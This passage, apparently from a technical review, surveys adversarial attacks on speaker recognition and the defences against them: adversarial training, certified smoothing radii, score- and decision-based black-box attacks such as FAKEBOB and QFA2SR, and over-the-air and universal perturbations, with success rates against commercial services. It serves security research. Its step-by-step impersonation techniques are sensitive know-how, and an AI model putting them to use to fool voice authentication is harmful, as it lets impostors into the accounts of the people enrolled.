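The L2 attack's perturbation is still quiet, at 37 dB below the speech. A perturbation that uses the full budget of 0.002 at every sample lies about 30 dB below the speech in these recordings, and in the earlier listening study most people noticed nothing at a similar level. The L2 attack used about a fifth of that power, and its PESQ score of 3.9 is close to "good". It needs less power partly because it can change a few influential samples by more than 0.002, which PGD training never allowed. A defence trained with a limit on each sample can therefore leave a model vulnerable to an attacker who limits total power, even when the perturbation is no easier to hear.

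The Kenansville attack, which removes components of the recording instead of adding a small computed perturbation, fooled the adversarially trained network as often as the ordinary one. Against the i-vector system, its changes were only 8.7 dB below the speech, far larger than any that PGD training covers. Chen and colleagues added Kenansville examples to the training, but this did not help against the attack and significantly reduced accuracy on clean speech. They suggest two reasons. The examples barely cross the decision boundary, so they are poor substitutes for the worst-case examples that adversarial training needs. They are also so distorted that learning from them harms recognition of ordinary voices.

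Combining adversarial training with compression of the acoustic features made AudioNet considerably more robust than adversarial training alone did, though that gain depends on both the preprocessing and the training.

### From training speakers to new ones

Every figure so far comes from closed-set identification of speakers in the network's training data. Jati and colleagues considered this a reasonable starting point because most verification networks are trained on the same task. These figures don't show whether the robustness carries over when the system compares embeddings of people who were not in the training data.

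A two-dimensional example shows how it might not. Suppose a network represents voices as directions in a plane, with two training speakers, Anna at 0° and Ben at 90°. It assigns each recording to the closer speaker, so the boundary lies at 45°. If a recording of Anna lies at 10° and an attacker can turn its embedding by up to 15°, the attacker can move it only as far as 25° towards Ben. The network still classifies it as Anna, so the recording counts as robust.

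Carla now enrols in a verification system built on the same network. Her embedding lies at 40°, and the system accepts any recording whose embedding is within 20° of hers. The embedding of Anna's recording starts 30° away, so the system rejects it. The attack moves it to 15° away, so the system accepts Anna as Carla. The attacker did not need to cross a boundary between training speakers.

Adversarial training discourages an embedding from moving towards a decision boundary, because the loss rises even before the embedding crosses it. Training on thousands of speakers instead of 251 would also put the boundaries closer together, so the network would have to limit this movement more to keep its classifications unchanged. Some robustness would therefore probably carry over to new speakers. The experiments on AudioNet cannot show how much, because they measured neither false acceptances nor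 movement of the embeddings.

Their figures cannot be converted into a false acceptance rate either. An attack counted as successful if it produced any of 250 wrong names, whereas an impostor has the harder task of matching one particular user. But a verification system may accept an embedding even when the claimed user is far from being the best match.

A more direct approach would compute perturbations against the verification decision itself. It could perturb one recording in a pair so that a matching pair looks different or a mismatched pair looks alike, and then train the network to judge the pair correctly. Jati and colleagues suggest a similar method, training with triplets, as future work. This training pulls together the embeddings of two recordings by one person and pushes away the embedding of a recording by someone else. Researchers had already found that it made image embeddings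 more robust.

Jati and colleagues describe an early verification experiment from 2019, in which Wang and colleagues added two penalties to the training of an end-to-end system. One used FGSM examples, and the other encouraged smooth output around each recording, much like the label-free method of Miyato and colleagues. The system's performance improved, but the only attack tested was FGSM, applied to the features instead of the waveform. Given the results of FGSM training on identification, a test with FGSM alone is weak evidence of how the system would perform against PGD.

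Studies from 2025 and 2026 that adversarially train a verification embedding are hard to find, though some may exist. Two recent defences for verification work on the recording instead of retraining the network. Bai and colleagues try to remove the perturbation before scoring, and *MDD* (2025) uses a detector to find altered recordings. Neither requires a company to recompute its stored voiceprints, as retraining would.

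### How noisy votes become a guarantee

Accuracy under attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may lower it, as the fall from 53.8% to 47.0% shows. Certified robustness gives a lower bound. It provides a radius R for each recording and a proof that no perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than R can change the system's output, whatever method the attacker uses.

The usual way to obtain such a proof is randomised smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the recording, asks the network who is speaking, and repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise. The most frequent answer becomes the smoothed system's answer. If the network names Anna with probability p under this noise, and p is above one half, the radius is

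R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the radius is 1.28σ.

The formula follows from how little a small shift changes a cloud of random points. Around the original recording, the noisy copies form a cloud, and a share p of it lies where the network says "Anna". A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by its length, ‖δ‖. The worst case for Anna is a straight boundary at right angles to that movement, because every point then moves directly towards the other side. Anna's share after the move is

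Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - ‖δ‖/σ).

In the worst arrangement, Anna's share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ equals σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other arrangement leaves her with at least as large a share, so she keeps the majority for every smaller perturbation. The argument does not depend on the network's structure.

In practice p is unknown, and the system has to estimate it from a limited number of votes. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, used 10,000 votes and allowed a 0.1% chance that the estimate was too high. Suppose all 10,000 votes agree. The true p could still be slightly below 1. The lowest value consistent with such a result at that confidence is 0.001 to the power 1/10,000, or 0.99931. Its Φ⁻¹ is 3.198, so with σ = 0.0025 the radius is

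R = 0.0025 × 3.198 = 0.0080.

This matches the median radius of 0.007996 that Park and colleagues report for both of their collections, spoken keywords and environmental sounds. The vote on the median clip was evidently unanimous, so only more votes or stronger noise could have enlarged its radius. Even 100,000 unanimous votes would raise the radius only from 3.20σ to 3.81σ.

The radius grows in proportion to the noise level as long as the votes still agree. But noise also masks the voice, so eventually the network's answers vary and p falls. Joshi and colleagues note that smoothing works only if the underlying network is robust to Gaussian noise. Collecting the votes also makes each decision slow. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that certification takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence, which was not feasible with a large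 speech recogniser. Adversarial training requires heavy computation during training but adds none to each decision.

### Certifying speaker identification

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, applied smoothing to systems that enrol new speakers. Instead of counting votes for names, their method averages the embeddings of the noisy copies and compares this average, g, with each enrolled speaker's stored embedding. Let c₁ be the nearest stored embedding and c₂ the second nearest. The method computes

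φ = ½ + ⟨g, c₁ - c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ - c₂‖),

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The value φ is one half when g is equally close to both speakers and rises as g moves towards the first. It then plays the part of p, and the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(φ).

Two ideal cases show how large a radius the method can give. All stored embeddings have length 1. If the averaged embedding coincides with c₁ and the nearest rival is 60° away, φ is 0.75 and the radius is 0.67σ. If the rival is 90° away, φ is 0.85 and the radius is 1.05σ. Both radii are far below the 3.81σ that a unanimous vote of 100,000 can certify, and enrolling more people shrinks the radius further by bringing the nearest rival closer. Korzh and colleagues also tested ordinary voting and obtained larger radii, but voting requires probabilities for a fixed set of speakers.

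The researchers tested ECAPA-TDNN and a network from Pyannote, a toolkit for working out who speaks when. In the standard setting, the system had 1,118 enrolled speakers with five recordings each. They tested it on three-second recordings of 118 people, with σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies. Before smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN identified 95.0% of the recordings correctly and the Pyannote network 88.3%. Smoothing raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate from 0.34% to 0.89% and the Pyannote network's from 1.17% to 1.40%.

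Certified accuracy is the share of recordings that the system identifies correctly with a certified radius above a given size. Korzh and colleagues measured it at radii up to 0.006 with σ = 0.01, and up to 0.015 in tests with σ as high as 0.05. With stronger noise, the method certified larger perturbations but was less accurate. Longer recordings and more enrolment recordings helped up to a point, while enrolling more speakers made certification harder. The method did slightly better throughout than an earlier one for averaged embeddings. Certification took about 30 seconds with the Pyannote network and 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN, presumably for each recording, which is too slow for verifying a caller during a phone call.

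The guarantee is also weaker than it appears. The method finds the two nearest speakers by estimating the distance to every enrolled speaker, and each estimate may fail with probability α. Korzh and colleagues give the overall chance of error as 1 - (1 - α)^(K+1) for K speakers, which is 67% with their standard values of α = 0.001 and K = 1,118. The real error rate is probably far lower, because the inequality behind the estimates is very conservative. A much smaller α would fix the formal guarantee and probably change the results little, since varying α between 0.01 and 0.0001 barely affected them.

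A limit more useful to an attacker is that each radius applies to only one recording. Another recording of the same person may have a smaller radius, or a radius of zero, and the attacker can start from whichever recording is easiest to alter.

Korzh and colleagues state that their method cannot certify verification, because it needs two enrolled speakers to compare. However, a similar argument seems possible with one speaker and a threshold. The system could average the cosine score over the noisy copies and rescale it so that it runs from 0 to 1. The same mathematics limits how fast such an average can change. If an impostor's rescaled score is a and the threshold is t, the system would go on rejecting the impostor for any perturbation smaller than

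σ · (Φ⁻¹(t) - Φ⁻¹(a)).

For a cosine of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.4, the rescaled values are 0.55 and 0.70. With σ = 0.01, the radius is 0.004, similar to the radii in the identification tests. The system would have to base its decisions on the averaged score, and someone would have to measure how many genuine users it then rejected.

### Noise on the waveform or on the features

A radius applies only in the space where the system added the noise. In June 2026, Park and colleagues compared noise added to the waveform with noise added to the features, which were the log energies in 64 frequency bands, in classifiers for keywords and environmental sounds.

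With σ = 0.02, the system classified 68.4% of the environmental sounds correctly with a radius above zero when the noise was added to the features, and 65.5% when it was added to the waveform. For keywords, the figures were 91.6% and 92.1%. With feature noise, the guarantee covers only small changes to the feature values. An attacker who submits audio changes the waveform, and a tiny change there can move the features a long way, so a guarantee for features does not convert into one for sound. The higher figure for environmental sounds therefore does not show that feature noise protects them better. Korzh and colleagues added their noise to the audio, so their radii apply to changes in the waveform.

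The same radius can also correspond to different signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) in different recordings. The median radius of 0.007996 corresponded to an SNR of 84 dB for keywords and 91 dB for environmental sounds. Park and colleagues scaled all clips to the same average amplitude, so the five-second environmental clips had five times the energy of the one-second keywords. The permitted perturbation had the same total energy in both, which made the SNR 7 dB higher for the environmental sounds.

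Clipping values to the range from -1 to 1 after adding the noise lowered the share of keywords with a correct, certified answer from 92.3% to 80.1%. The guarantee still held, but it applied to the system with clipping included. The drop was probably due largely to the scaling of the audio. The reported SNR values imply a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, so a large part of every recording lies outside the range even without noise.

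### Certified radii and attackers' budgets

Attack studies usually limit the change to each sample, while certificates limit the L2 norm of all the changes together. A fixed recording length makes these limits comparable. If every sample of a three-second recording with 48,000 samples changes by 0.002, the L2 norm is 0.002 × √48,000 = 0.44. The table puts other perturbations on the same scale, assuming speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.07.

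| Perturbation of a three-second recording | L2 norm | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Largest radius examined by Korzh and colleagues, σ = 0.01 | 0.006 | 68 dB |
| One 16-bit level at every sample | 0.0067 | 67 dB |
| Largest radius examined with σ up to 0.05 | 0.015 | 60 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner on ordinary AudioNet | 0.025 | 56 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner on adversarially trained AudioNet | 0.22 | 37 dB |
| Full budget of 0.002 at every sample | 0.44 | 31 dB |

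The usual attack budget is about 73 times the largest radius examined at the standard noise level, and 29 times the largest examined at any level. A radius of 0.006 does not cover a change of one 16-bit level at every sample. The Carlini-Wagner rows come from a different network and longer recordings, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. They suggest that the certificates mostly rule out attacks with perturbations smaller than an attacker would normally need against an undefended network.

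A smoothed system can withstand perturbations larger than its certified radius. Korzh and colleagues also attacked the Pyannote network with PGD and found that it withstood much larger perturbations than the certificates covered, with and without smoothing. They add that stronger attacks exist and might bring the measured robustness closer to the certified level. Whether a system is safe against perturbations between the certified and measured levels is unknown.

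More noise could not close the gap. Certifying robustness to a perturbation of norm 0.44 with 100,000 unanimous votes would require σ to be at least 0.44 / 3.81, or about 0.115. Noise at that level would be louder than the speech, and the network would still have to identify the right speaker in every vote. The norm of a full-budget perturbation grows with the square root of the recording's length, so longer recordings would need even more noise. At twelve seconds the norm is 0.88, and σ would have to double.

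## Attacks that see only scores or decisions

A black-box attacker who submits recordings may get back a score for each enrolled speaker or only the decision. An attacker who can't submit recordings in advance has to prepare the attack without feedback.

### FAKEBOB's loss and gradient estimates

Chen and colleagues designed FAKEBOB in 2019 for attackers who can see scores. In open-set identification, where t is the speaker the attacker wants to pass for, its loss is

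f(x) = max{ max(θ, highest score of any other speaker) - Sₜ(x), -κ }.

In the earlier example, the threshold θ was 1.45 and the recording scored -1 against Carla, so an attacker impersonating Carla starts with a loss of 1.45 - (-1) = 2.45. If Carla's score rises to 0.5, it exceeds Ben's 0.4, but the loss is still 0.95, so the search continues until her score reaches the threshold. Attacks designed for image classifiers have no threshold in their loss and could stop too early.

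The attacker can't compute the gradient of this loss, so FAKEBOB estimates it from random probes, using a method called natural evolution strategies. In each round it draws 25 patterns of random noise and both adds each one to the recording and subtracts it, which makes 50 variants. If uⱼ is the noise in variant j and σ = 0.001 its scale, the estimate is

g = (1 / 50σ) · Σⱼ f(x + σuⱼ) uⱼ.

Each pair of variants measures the slope of the loss along one random direction, and the sum combines the 25 slopes into a gradient estimate. As in PGD, the attacker then changes the recording by a small step against the sign of the estimate, staying within the perturbation budget.

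Twenty-five directions give only a very rough estimate of a gradient with 48,000 entries, one for each sample in three seconds of audio. If the score is linear with equal weights, a step based on this estimate moves the score only about 1.8% as far as a step based on the exact gradient. That is still four times the typical effect of random noise of the same size, and the step nearly always moves the score in the right direction, so the gains add up over many rounds.

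### Estimating the hidden threshold

FAKEBOB needs the acceptance threshold θ for its loss, but the system does not reveal it. If the attacker's estimate is too low, the system rejects the finished recording, and if it is too high, the attack wastes queries. FAKEBOB therefore starts with a rejected recording, whose highest score must be below θ, and raises that score in small steps until the system accepts the recording. It uses the accepted recording's score as its estimate, which cannot be too low because the system accepted a recording with that score.

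On the i-vector PLDA system, the estimated threshold was 1.47 when the true threshold was 1.45. For four other thresholds, up to 1.84, the estimates were also only 0.02 or 0.03 too high. Each estimate took between 10 and 14 minutes.

### How well FAKEBOB worked

The table shows the results of targeted attacks on open-set identification with a perturbation budget of 0.002. The GMM system is an older design that scores recordings with Gaussian mixtures, without i-vectors.

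| System | Success | Average rounds of 50 queries | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector PLDA | 99% | 86 | 31.5 dB |
| GMM | 99% | 38 | 31.4 dB |
| x-vector PLDA | 100% | 95 | 32.0 dB |

FAKEBOB took 4,300 queries and 38 minutes on average to attack the i-vector system. It needed 32 rounds when the impostor and the target had the same gender and 140 when they did not. The system's threshold was lenient and let in 7.9% of ordinary impostors. With a stricter threshold, set at the equal error rate (EER) of 2.2%, FAKEBOB still succeeded in 99% of cases and needed 125 rounds. Reducing the perturbation budget had a larger effect. In closed-set identification, halving it to 0.001 cut the success rate against the i-vector system from 99% to 41%.

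These figures come from very few speakers. The open-set attacks tried to pass off each of 20 recordings from four impostors as each of five target speakers, for 100 attacks in total. If the attacks were independent, 99 successes would put the true success rate above about 94%. But the attacks reuse the same nine people, so they are weak evidence of how much success varies between speakers.

Chen and colleagues also attacked TalentedSoft, a commercial Chinese service that returned scores. They used five target speakers and 20 impostors with one recording each. All the attacks succeeded, taking 2,500 queries on average.

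### Searching over voices instead of waveforms

FAKEBOB needs thousands of queries largely because it adjusts every audio sample separately. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead search over 512-number speaker embeddings and use a speech synthesiser to turn each embedding into sound. With 25 pairs of probes, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients of a linear score is about √(25/512), or 0.22, compared with about 0.02 for a waveform of 48,000 samples.

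This only works if the synthesised speech has nearly the same embedding as the one given to the synthesiser, and ordinary text-to-speech does not match it closely enough. When Hwang and colleagues gave the public model YourTTS the embedding of a real recording, the embedding of its output had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original. The average was 0.65 for two real recordings of the same person and 0.14 for recordings of different people.

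They therefore retrained YourTTS, always with the same text, to reverse a speaker network that they ran locally. One loss rewards a match between the input embedding and the embedding of the output speech. The other compares voices in pairs and penalises any change in their similarity. The average similarity rose to 0.84 with both losses and 0.90 with the first alone. But against one of the target systems at a strict threshold, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with both losses and only 6% with the first alone, apparently because the model had overfitted to the local network.

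The targets were five recent neural verification systems with EERs between 0.76% and 1.54%. The table averages results over all five systems, with 100 target recordings. The strict threshold gives more weight to avoiding false acceptances, and the query counts include only successful attacks.

| What the attack adjusts | Success at EER threshold | Queries | Success at strict threshold | Queries |
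|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, with no perturbation budget | 100% | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 |
| Embedding, original YourTTS | 97% | 4,400 | 72.6% | 11,000 |
| Embedding, retrained model | 100% | 300 | 100% | 800 |

The waveform search in the table resembles FAKEBOB but can change the recording without limit. Hwang and colleagues also ran FAKEBOB on the same five systems, with its usual limit of 0.002 on the change to the recording. It succeeded in 181 of 250 trials and needed between 11,600 and 14,200 queries, depending on the system. That is roughly twice the 6,250 queries it needed in 2019 against the i-vector system with its threshold at the EER. The newer networks may be harder to attack this way, but the two studies used different speakers and recordings.

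The comparison with FAKEBOB is also uneven because FAKEBOB alters an impostor's recording so slightly that people still hear the impostor, while the new attack produces a synthetic voice reading a fixed sentence. This synthetic speech has no original recording to stay close to, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. A detector of synthetic speech could in principle catch it. The one detector that Hwang and colleagues tried flagged 12.6% of the attack's output as fake, against 55.9% for the original YourTTS and 8.1% for genuine speech.

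Their second attack needs only 50 queries, all chosen in advance. The attacker prepares 50 recordings whose embeddings are nearly orthogonal on the attacker's own network. The target system's score for each recording is roughly the cosine between that recording's embedding and the victim's, so the scores give 50 linear equations for the victim's embedding. These equations can't fully determine the embedding, which has 512 dimensions, and the solution had a cosine similarity of only about 0.31 with the true embedding.

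The retrained synthesiser nevertheless turned these rough estimates into speech that the five systems accepted in 62% to 92% of cases at the EER threshold, and in 17% to 60% at the strict one. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the synthesiser moves a noisy embedding closer to a realistic one because it was trained on embeddings of real speech. Neither attack requires a recording of the victim.

The first attack also succeeded every time against two Chinese-language networks, using 200 to 1,400 queries on average. The researchers did not test any i-vector systems or commercial services. By early 2025, large providers had restricted tests of their services, and two smaller vendors did not give permission.

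### SirenAttack, Kenansville and Occam

SirenAttack also searches using scores, but without estimating a gradient. In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested a similar method, particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate recordings moves towards the best ones found so far. It succeeded in 33% of attacks on the i-vector system, compared with 99% for FAKEBOB. It always succeeded when the target's initial score was between 1 and 1.5, close to the threshold, and never when that score was below -0.5.

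If the system returns only decisions, a small change to the recording usually leaves the output the same, so the attacker has no gradient to measure. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares earlier attacks and describes two, Kenansville and Occam, that work under this restriction. Kenansville, which removes parts of the signal, needs only about 15 queries, presumably because the attacker only has to find out how much to remove. However, the attacker cannot choose whom the system will name, and the attack's success rate on Microsoft's Azure service was between 5% and 37%.

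Occam's targeted attacks succeeded every time against Azure and the Chinese service Jingdong, using about 10,000 queries. An attacker can therefore impersonate a chosen speaker without seeing any scores. Occam used about four times as many queries as FAKEBOB did on TalentedSoft, but the services differ, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how many more queries an attacker needs when scores are hidden.

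### Transfer without queries

An attacker who cannot query the target has to rely on transfer from a substitute system, or surrogate. The 2019 study reported transfer rates of 34% to 68% for FAKEBOB in most settings, a range that describes attacks computed on the GMM system and tested on eight i-vector systems and an x-vector system. Attacks computed on an i-vector system succeeded every time against five other i-vector systems that differed from it in one setting. They succeeded 67.5% of the time when the training data differed, 40% against the x-vector system, and 5% against the GMM system.

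These transfer attacks were much louder than the direct ones, with a budget of 0.05, 25 times as large. Their signal-to-noise ratios were roughly 8 dB, so the perturbation had about a sixth of the power of the speech. The 99% success rate and the transfer rates therefore come from very different recordings.

Azure returned no numerical scores in 2019, so Chen and colleagues attacked it with adversarial recordings computed on the GMM system. In open-set identification, Azure identified 26% of the recordings as the intended speaker, and 34% with a perturbation budget of 0.1. In verification, it refused 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten, or 0.5% of all attempts. The study reports a 10% success rate because it excludes the refused recordings.

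QFA2SR, which Chen and colleagues published in 2023, was designed to transfer better. They had found that ordinary perturbations succeeded against most targets less than 6% of the time, even when the surrogate had the same architecture, training data, features and scoring method as the target. They compare the problem to overfitting, because a perturbation with 16,000 adjustable values per second of audio can exploit quirks that only the surrogate has. QFA2SR counters this in three ways.

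First, for targeted attacks, QFA2SR uses a loss that raises the target speaker's score and ignores the other speakers. Second, it attacks four surrogates at once: an i-vector PLDA system, ECAPA-TDNN, and x-vectors with both PLDA and cosine scoring. PLDA scores have no fixed range, while cosines lie between -1 and 1, so the PLDA systems could dominate a plain sum of the losses. QFA2SR therefore rescales each loss by its running mean and spread. Third, it randomly alters the recording and its features at every step, for example by adding echo or noise, changing the speed, or deleting short stretches. A perturbation that still works after these changes is less likely to depend on details specific to one surrogate.

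Each step takes 60 gradient calculations, from four surrogates, three combinations of random changes and five draws of each combination. The full 300 steps take 18,000 calculations, but all of them run on the attacker's own computer.

The next table shows how often the resulting recordings passed for the intended speaker on three commercial services. The attackers had recordings of the enrolled speakers, but not those used to enrol them.

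| Service | FAKEBOB | PGD without a random start | QFA2SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 3.1% | 12.7% | 82.8% |
| iFlytek | 0% | 15.5% | 39.5% |
| TalentedSoft | 2.4% | 6.5% | 27.4% |

The random changes contributed most. When the attackers had the actual enrolment recordings, the success rate on Azure rose from 18.9% to 27.2% with the new loss, to 42.8% with several surrogates, and to 89.6% with the random changes. Knowing the other enrolled speakers made almost no difference to targeted attacks.

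In verification with a prescribed phrase, QFA2SR succeeded in 61.9% of cases on Azure and 66% on Jingdong, compared with 10% and 40% for a public voice-cloning tool. Azure's noise check, if it was still in place, was evidently no longer much of an obstacle. The ten recordings that passed it in 2019 had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 11.5 dB, and the QFA2SR recordings averaged 11.8 dB.

Chen and colleagues call QFA2SR imperceptible, but the term applies to the speaker's apparent identity, not to the noise. The recordings sent to the three services had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11 dB, so the noise was over a hundred times as powerful, relative to the speech, as in FAKEBOB's direct attacks. Their PESQ score was 1.2, near the bottom of the scale. In a listening study, 126 participants said in 76.7% of their answers that an altered recording and the target's real voice came from different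 people. They did not have to say whether they heard noise, but many probably did. The attack is therefore more useful against automatic systems than against attentive listeners.

QFA2SR also needs several recordings of the target speaker to enrol in its surrogates. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan and Liu, 2023) reduces this to one short sentence. The attack uses voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, to generate more samples in the target speaker's voice, called parrot speech. It trains a surrogate on these samples and computes adversarial examples on that surrogate without probing the real system. Flaws in the converted voice could carry over to the surrogate, so the attack depends on how well voice conversion preserves the features the real system uses to recognise the speaker.

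### Hiding or rounding the scores

A system that returns only decisions is safe from FAKEBOB's direct attack, SirenAttack and both attacks by Hwang and colleagues, but it remains vulnerable to Occam and to transfer attacks. The scores also have to be kept out of the software on the user's device, not just off the screen. Hwang and colleagues point out that an app that displays only "accept" or "reject" may still receive the score from the server, and that an attacker who controls the device can inspect a comparison that runs on it.

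Rounding the scores would be a milder measure. With a linear score and three seconds of audio, one of FAKEBOB's probes typically changes the score by only 0.2% as much as the full perturbation would. If the full perturbation raises the score by 3, a probe changes it by about 0.007, and rounding to one decimal place would hide nearly all of these changes. The attacker could use louder probes, since no person has to listen to them, but they would give a less accurate estimate of the local slope.

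Rounding scores would probably be less effective against the 50-query attack. The attack worked even though scores from the attackers' own network differed from the target systems' scores by 0.07 to 0.08 on average for the same pair of recordings. Rounding a cosine to one decimal place changes it by at most 0.05. Neither FAKEBOB's developers nor Hwang and colleagues tested rounded scores.

### Limiting the number of queries

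Jingdong allowed two queries a second and 500 a day, and charged 500 yuan for 1,000 queries. The table applies these limits and this price to each attack's query count, though most of the counts come from other systems.

| Attack | Feedback used | Queries | Days needed | Cost in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAKEBOB on TalentedSoft | Scores | 2,500 | 5 | 1,250 |
| FAKEBOB on newer networks | Scores | 13,400 | 27 | 6,700 |
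| SirenAttack | Scores | 7,500 | 15 | 3,750 |
| Occam | Decisions | 10,000 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Kenansville | Decisions | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| Embedding search | Scores | 300 | 1 | 150 |
| 50 prepared recordings | Scores | 50 | 1 | 25 |

Such limits delay the older targeted attacks by days or weeks, but a patient attacker can wait. They hardly affect the attacks from 2026. A bank could stop every targeted attack in the table by blocking voice login after a few failed attempts on one account, but anyone could then lock a customer out by failing on purpose.

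A strict limit on attempts also does little against recordings prepared without queries. QFA2SR's success rate on Jingdong rose from 66% to 96% when attackers could submit up to four recordings, so even a limit of four attempts would have stopped few of these attacks.

### Randomising the system

If the system randomly changes each recording before scoring it, the same recording gets a slightly different score each time. This makes it hard for FAKEBOB to separate the effect of its probes from the random variation. If this variation is typically 0.07, ten times the effect of a probe in the example above, the attacker would have to repeat each probe 100 times and average the scores just to reduce the variation to the size of that effect. This would increase the number of queries from 4,300 to 430,000.

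The 2023 experiments support this indirectly. When Chen and colleagues ran FAKEBOB on surrogates with QFA2SR's random changes, its transfer rate to Azure fell from 17.5% to 3.8%. They attribute the drop to unreliable gradient estimates. Raising the number of probes per estimate from 50 to 1,000 helped only slightly, and would have required 200,000 queries for a single recording. The random changes were severe, though, and a real service that deleted parts of its customers' speech would reject more of those customers.

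The same changes more than doubled the success of the attack that used exact gradients, from 42.8% to 89.6%. An attacker with surrogates can average over the randomness without querying the system and find a perturbation that still works despite it. Randomising the system therefore defends against attackers who learn from its scores, but much less against those who prepare their recordings on surrogates.

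## Attacks played through loudspeakers, and one perturbation for many recordings

Most of the attacks described so far sent a sound file or features straight to the system. A smart speaker or a locked phone accepts only sound, so the attacker has to play the recording through a loudspeaker. What the microphone picks up differs from the original file, and this can ruin a perturbation computed sample by sample.

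### What playback changes

*AS2T* (2022), a study of attacks on 14 speaker recognition models, attributes the change to devices, echo and background noise. If x is the original speech and δ the perturbation, the microphone records roughly

y = r ∗ h ∗ (x + δ) + n.

Here h describes how the loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, r describes the room, and n is the noise. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and scaled copies of a signal:

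(r ∗ x)ₜ = r₀xₜ + r₁xₜ₋₁ + r₂xₜ₋₂ + …

The list r is the room impulse response, the sound that would reach the microphone if the loudspeaker emitted a single click. A real room has thousands of echoes, but a simplified room might have only one, with half the amplitude of the direct sound, arriving 2 milliseconds late because its path is 69 cm longer. At 500 Hz the echo arrives in step with the direct sound and raises the amplitude by half. At 250 Hz it arrives half a cycle late and halves the amplitude.

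A short impulse response should weaken an attack only slightly if the system uses logarithmic features. It multiplies the speech and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, which adds a constant to the logarithm, and many systems remove that constant by subtracting each feature's average. This may be why *AS2T* found the effect of the devices too small to need modelling. Echoes that outlast a frame are worse for the attacker because they mix sound from earlier frames into later ones.

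Timing becomes a problem if the attacker plays only the perturbation while someone speaks live. Sound travels about 2 cm between consecutive samples at 16 kHz, so moving the loudspeaker 9 cm further away delays the perturbation by about four samples, which is enough to reverse its sign at 2,000 Hz. The attacker also can't know exactly when each word will begin.

### FAKEBOB through a loudspeaker

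In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested FAKEBOB, the black-box attack that estimates gradients from the system's scores, over the air. They played each adversarial recording in a room of 10 by 4 metres, recorded it with a phone, and submitted the new recording to the system. They relied on a large perturbation budget of 0.05 and a large confidence margin instead of modelling the room.

With a portable loudspeaker one metre from an iPhone, the attack on the i-vector PLDA system succeeded 100% of the time in open-set identification, 80% in closed-set identification and 76% in verification. With other loudspeakers and a second phone, the success rate in open-set identification ranged from 75% to 100%. The next table gives success rates by distance.

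| Distance | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m | 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Genuine users rejected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 32% |

Distance reduced the attack's success more than it reduced ordinary recognition. At four metres the system still accepted 90% of genuine recordings, but only 40% of the attacks succeeded. Background noise had a similar effect. The team played the voices at 65 dB on average. White noise at 60 dB cut the attack's success rate to 57%, while the system rejected 30% of genuine users. With noise at 65 dB, the attack succeeded 20% of the time and the system rejected 40% of genuine users.

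They also report 70% success against Microsoft's Azure service, but they played only the 26% of recordings that had already fooled Azure when submitted as files. An attacker starting with the full set would therefore have succeeded about 18% of the time.

### Computing a perturbation for many rooms

Instead of making the perturbation louder, an attacker can include playback in the optimisation:

minimise over δ the average of f(r ∗ (x + δ) + n), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

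The average runs over many room responses r and noises n. Convolution is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient through it. At each step, *AS2T* draws several room responses and noises at random, averages the loss over them, and updates the perturbation. The random changes in QFA2SR serve the same purpose.

A simulator can compute the room responses from the room's size, the absorption of its walls and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. An attacker with access to the room can instead measure the response by playing a test sound, and the measurement then includes the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), which targets speech transcription, used more than 700 simulated rooms at once. It also applied a typical device response twice, once before the room response for the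 loudspeaker and once after it for the microphone.

### One perturbation for any utterance

The perturbations in earlier sections each belong to one recording, and the attacker has to compute a new one for every sentence. A universal perturbation is computed once and added to any utterance. The attacker finds it by averaging the loss over many training utterances xᵢ as well as many rooms:

minimise over δ the average of f(r ∗ (xᵢ + δ)).

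Finding one δ that works for many recordings is harder, because the attacker can't tailor it to the details of a particular recording. But the attacker can then play it while someone is talking, without knowing what that person will say.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, computed such perturbations for an x-vector system with PLDA scoring. The system correctly identified which of 109 English speakers was talking in 92.8% of 8,896 unaltered test utterances. In a white-box attack, the researchers computed one second of noise for each target speaker, repeated it for the length of each utterance, and measured how often the system mistook the other 108 speakers for the target.

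To imitate playback, they simulated a room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres with 120 random placements of the loudspeaker and microphone. They used 100 placements to compute the perturbations and the other 20 to test them. The table shows average success rates.

| Budget ε | No room | Simulated room, perturbation computed without room responses | Simulated room, perturbation computed with room responses |
|---|---|---|---|
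| 0.05 | 99.95% | 1.33% | 90.19% |
| 0.03 | 98.40% | not reported | 86.17% |
| 0.01 | 83.82% | not reported | 78.25% |

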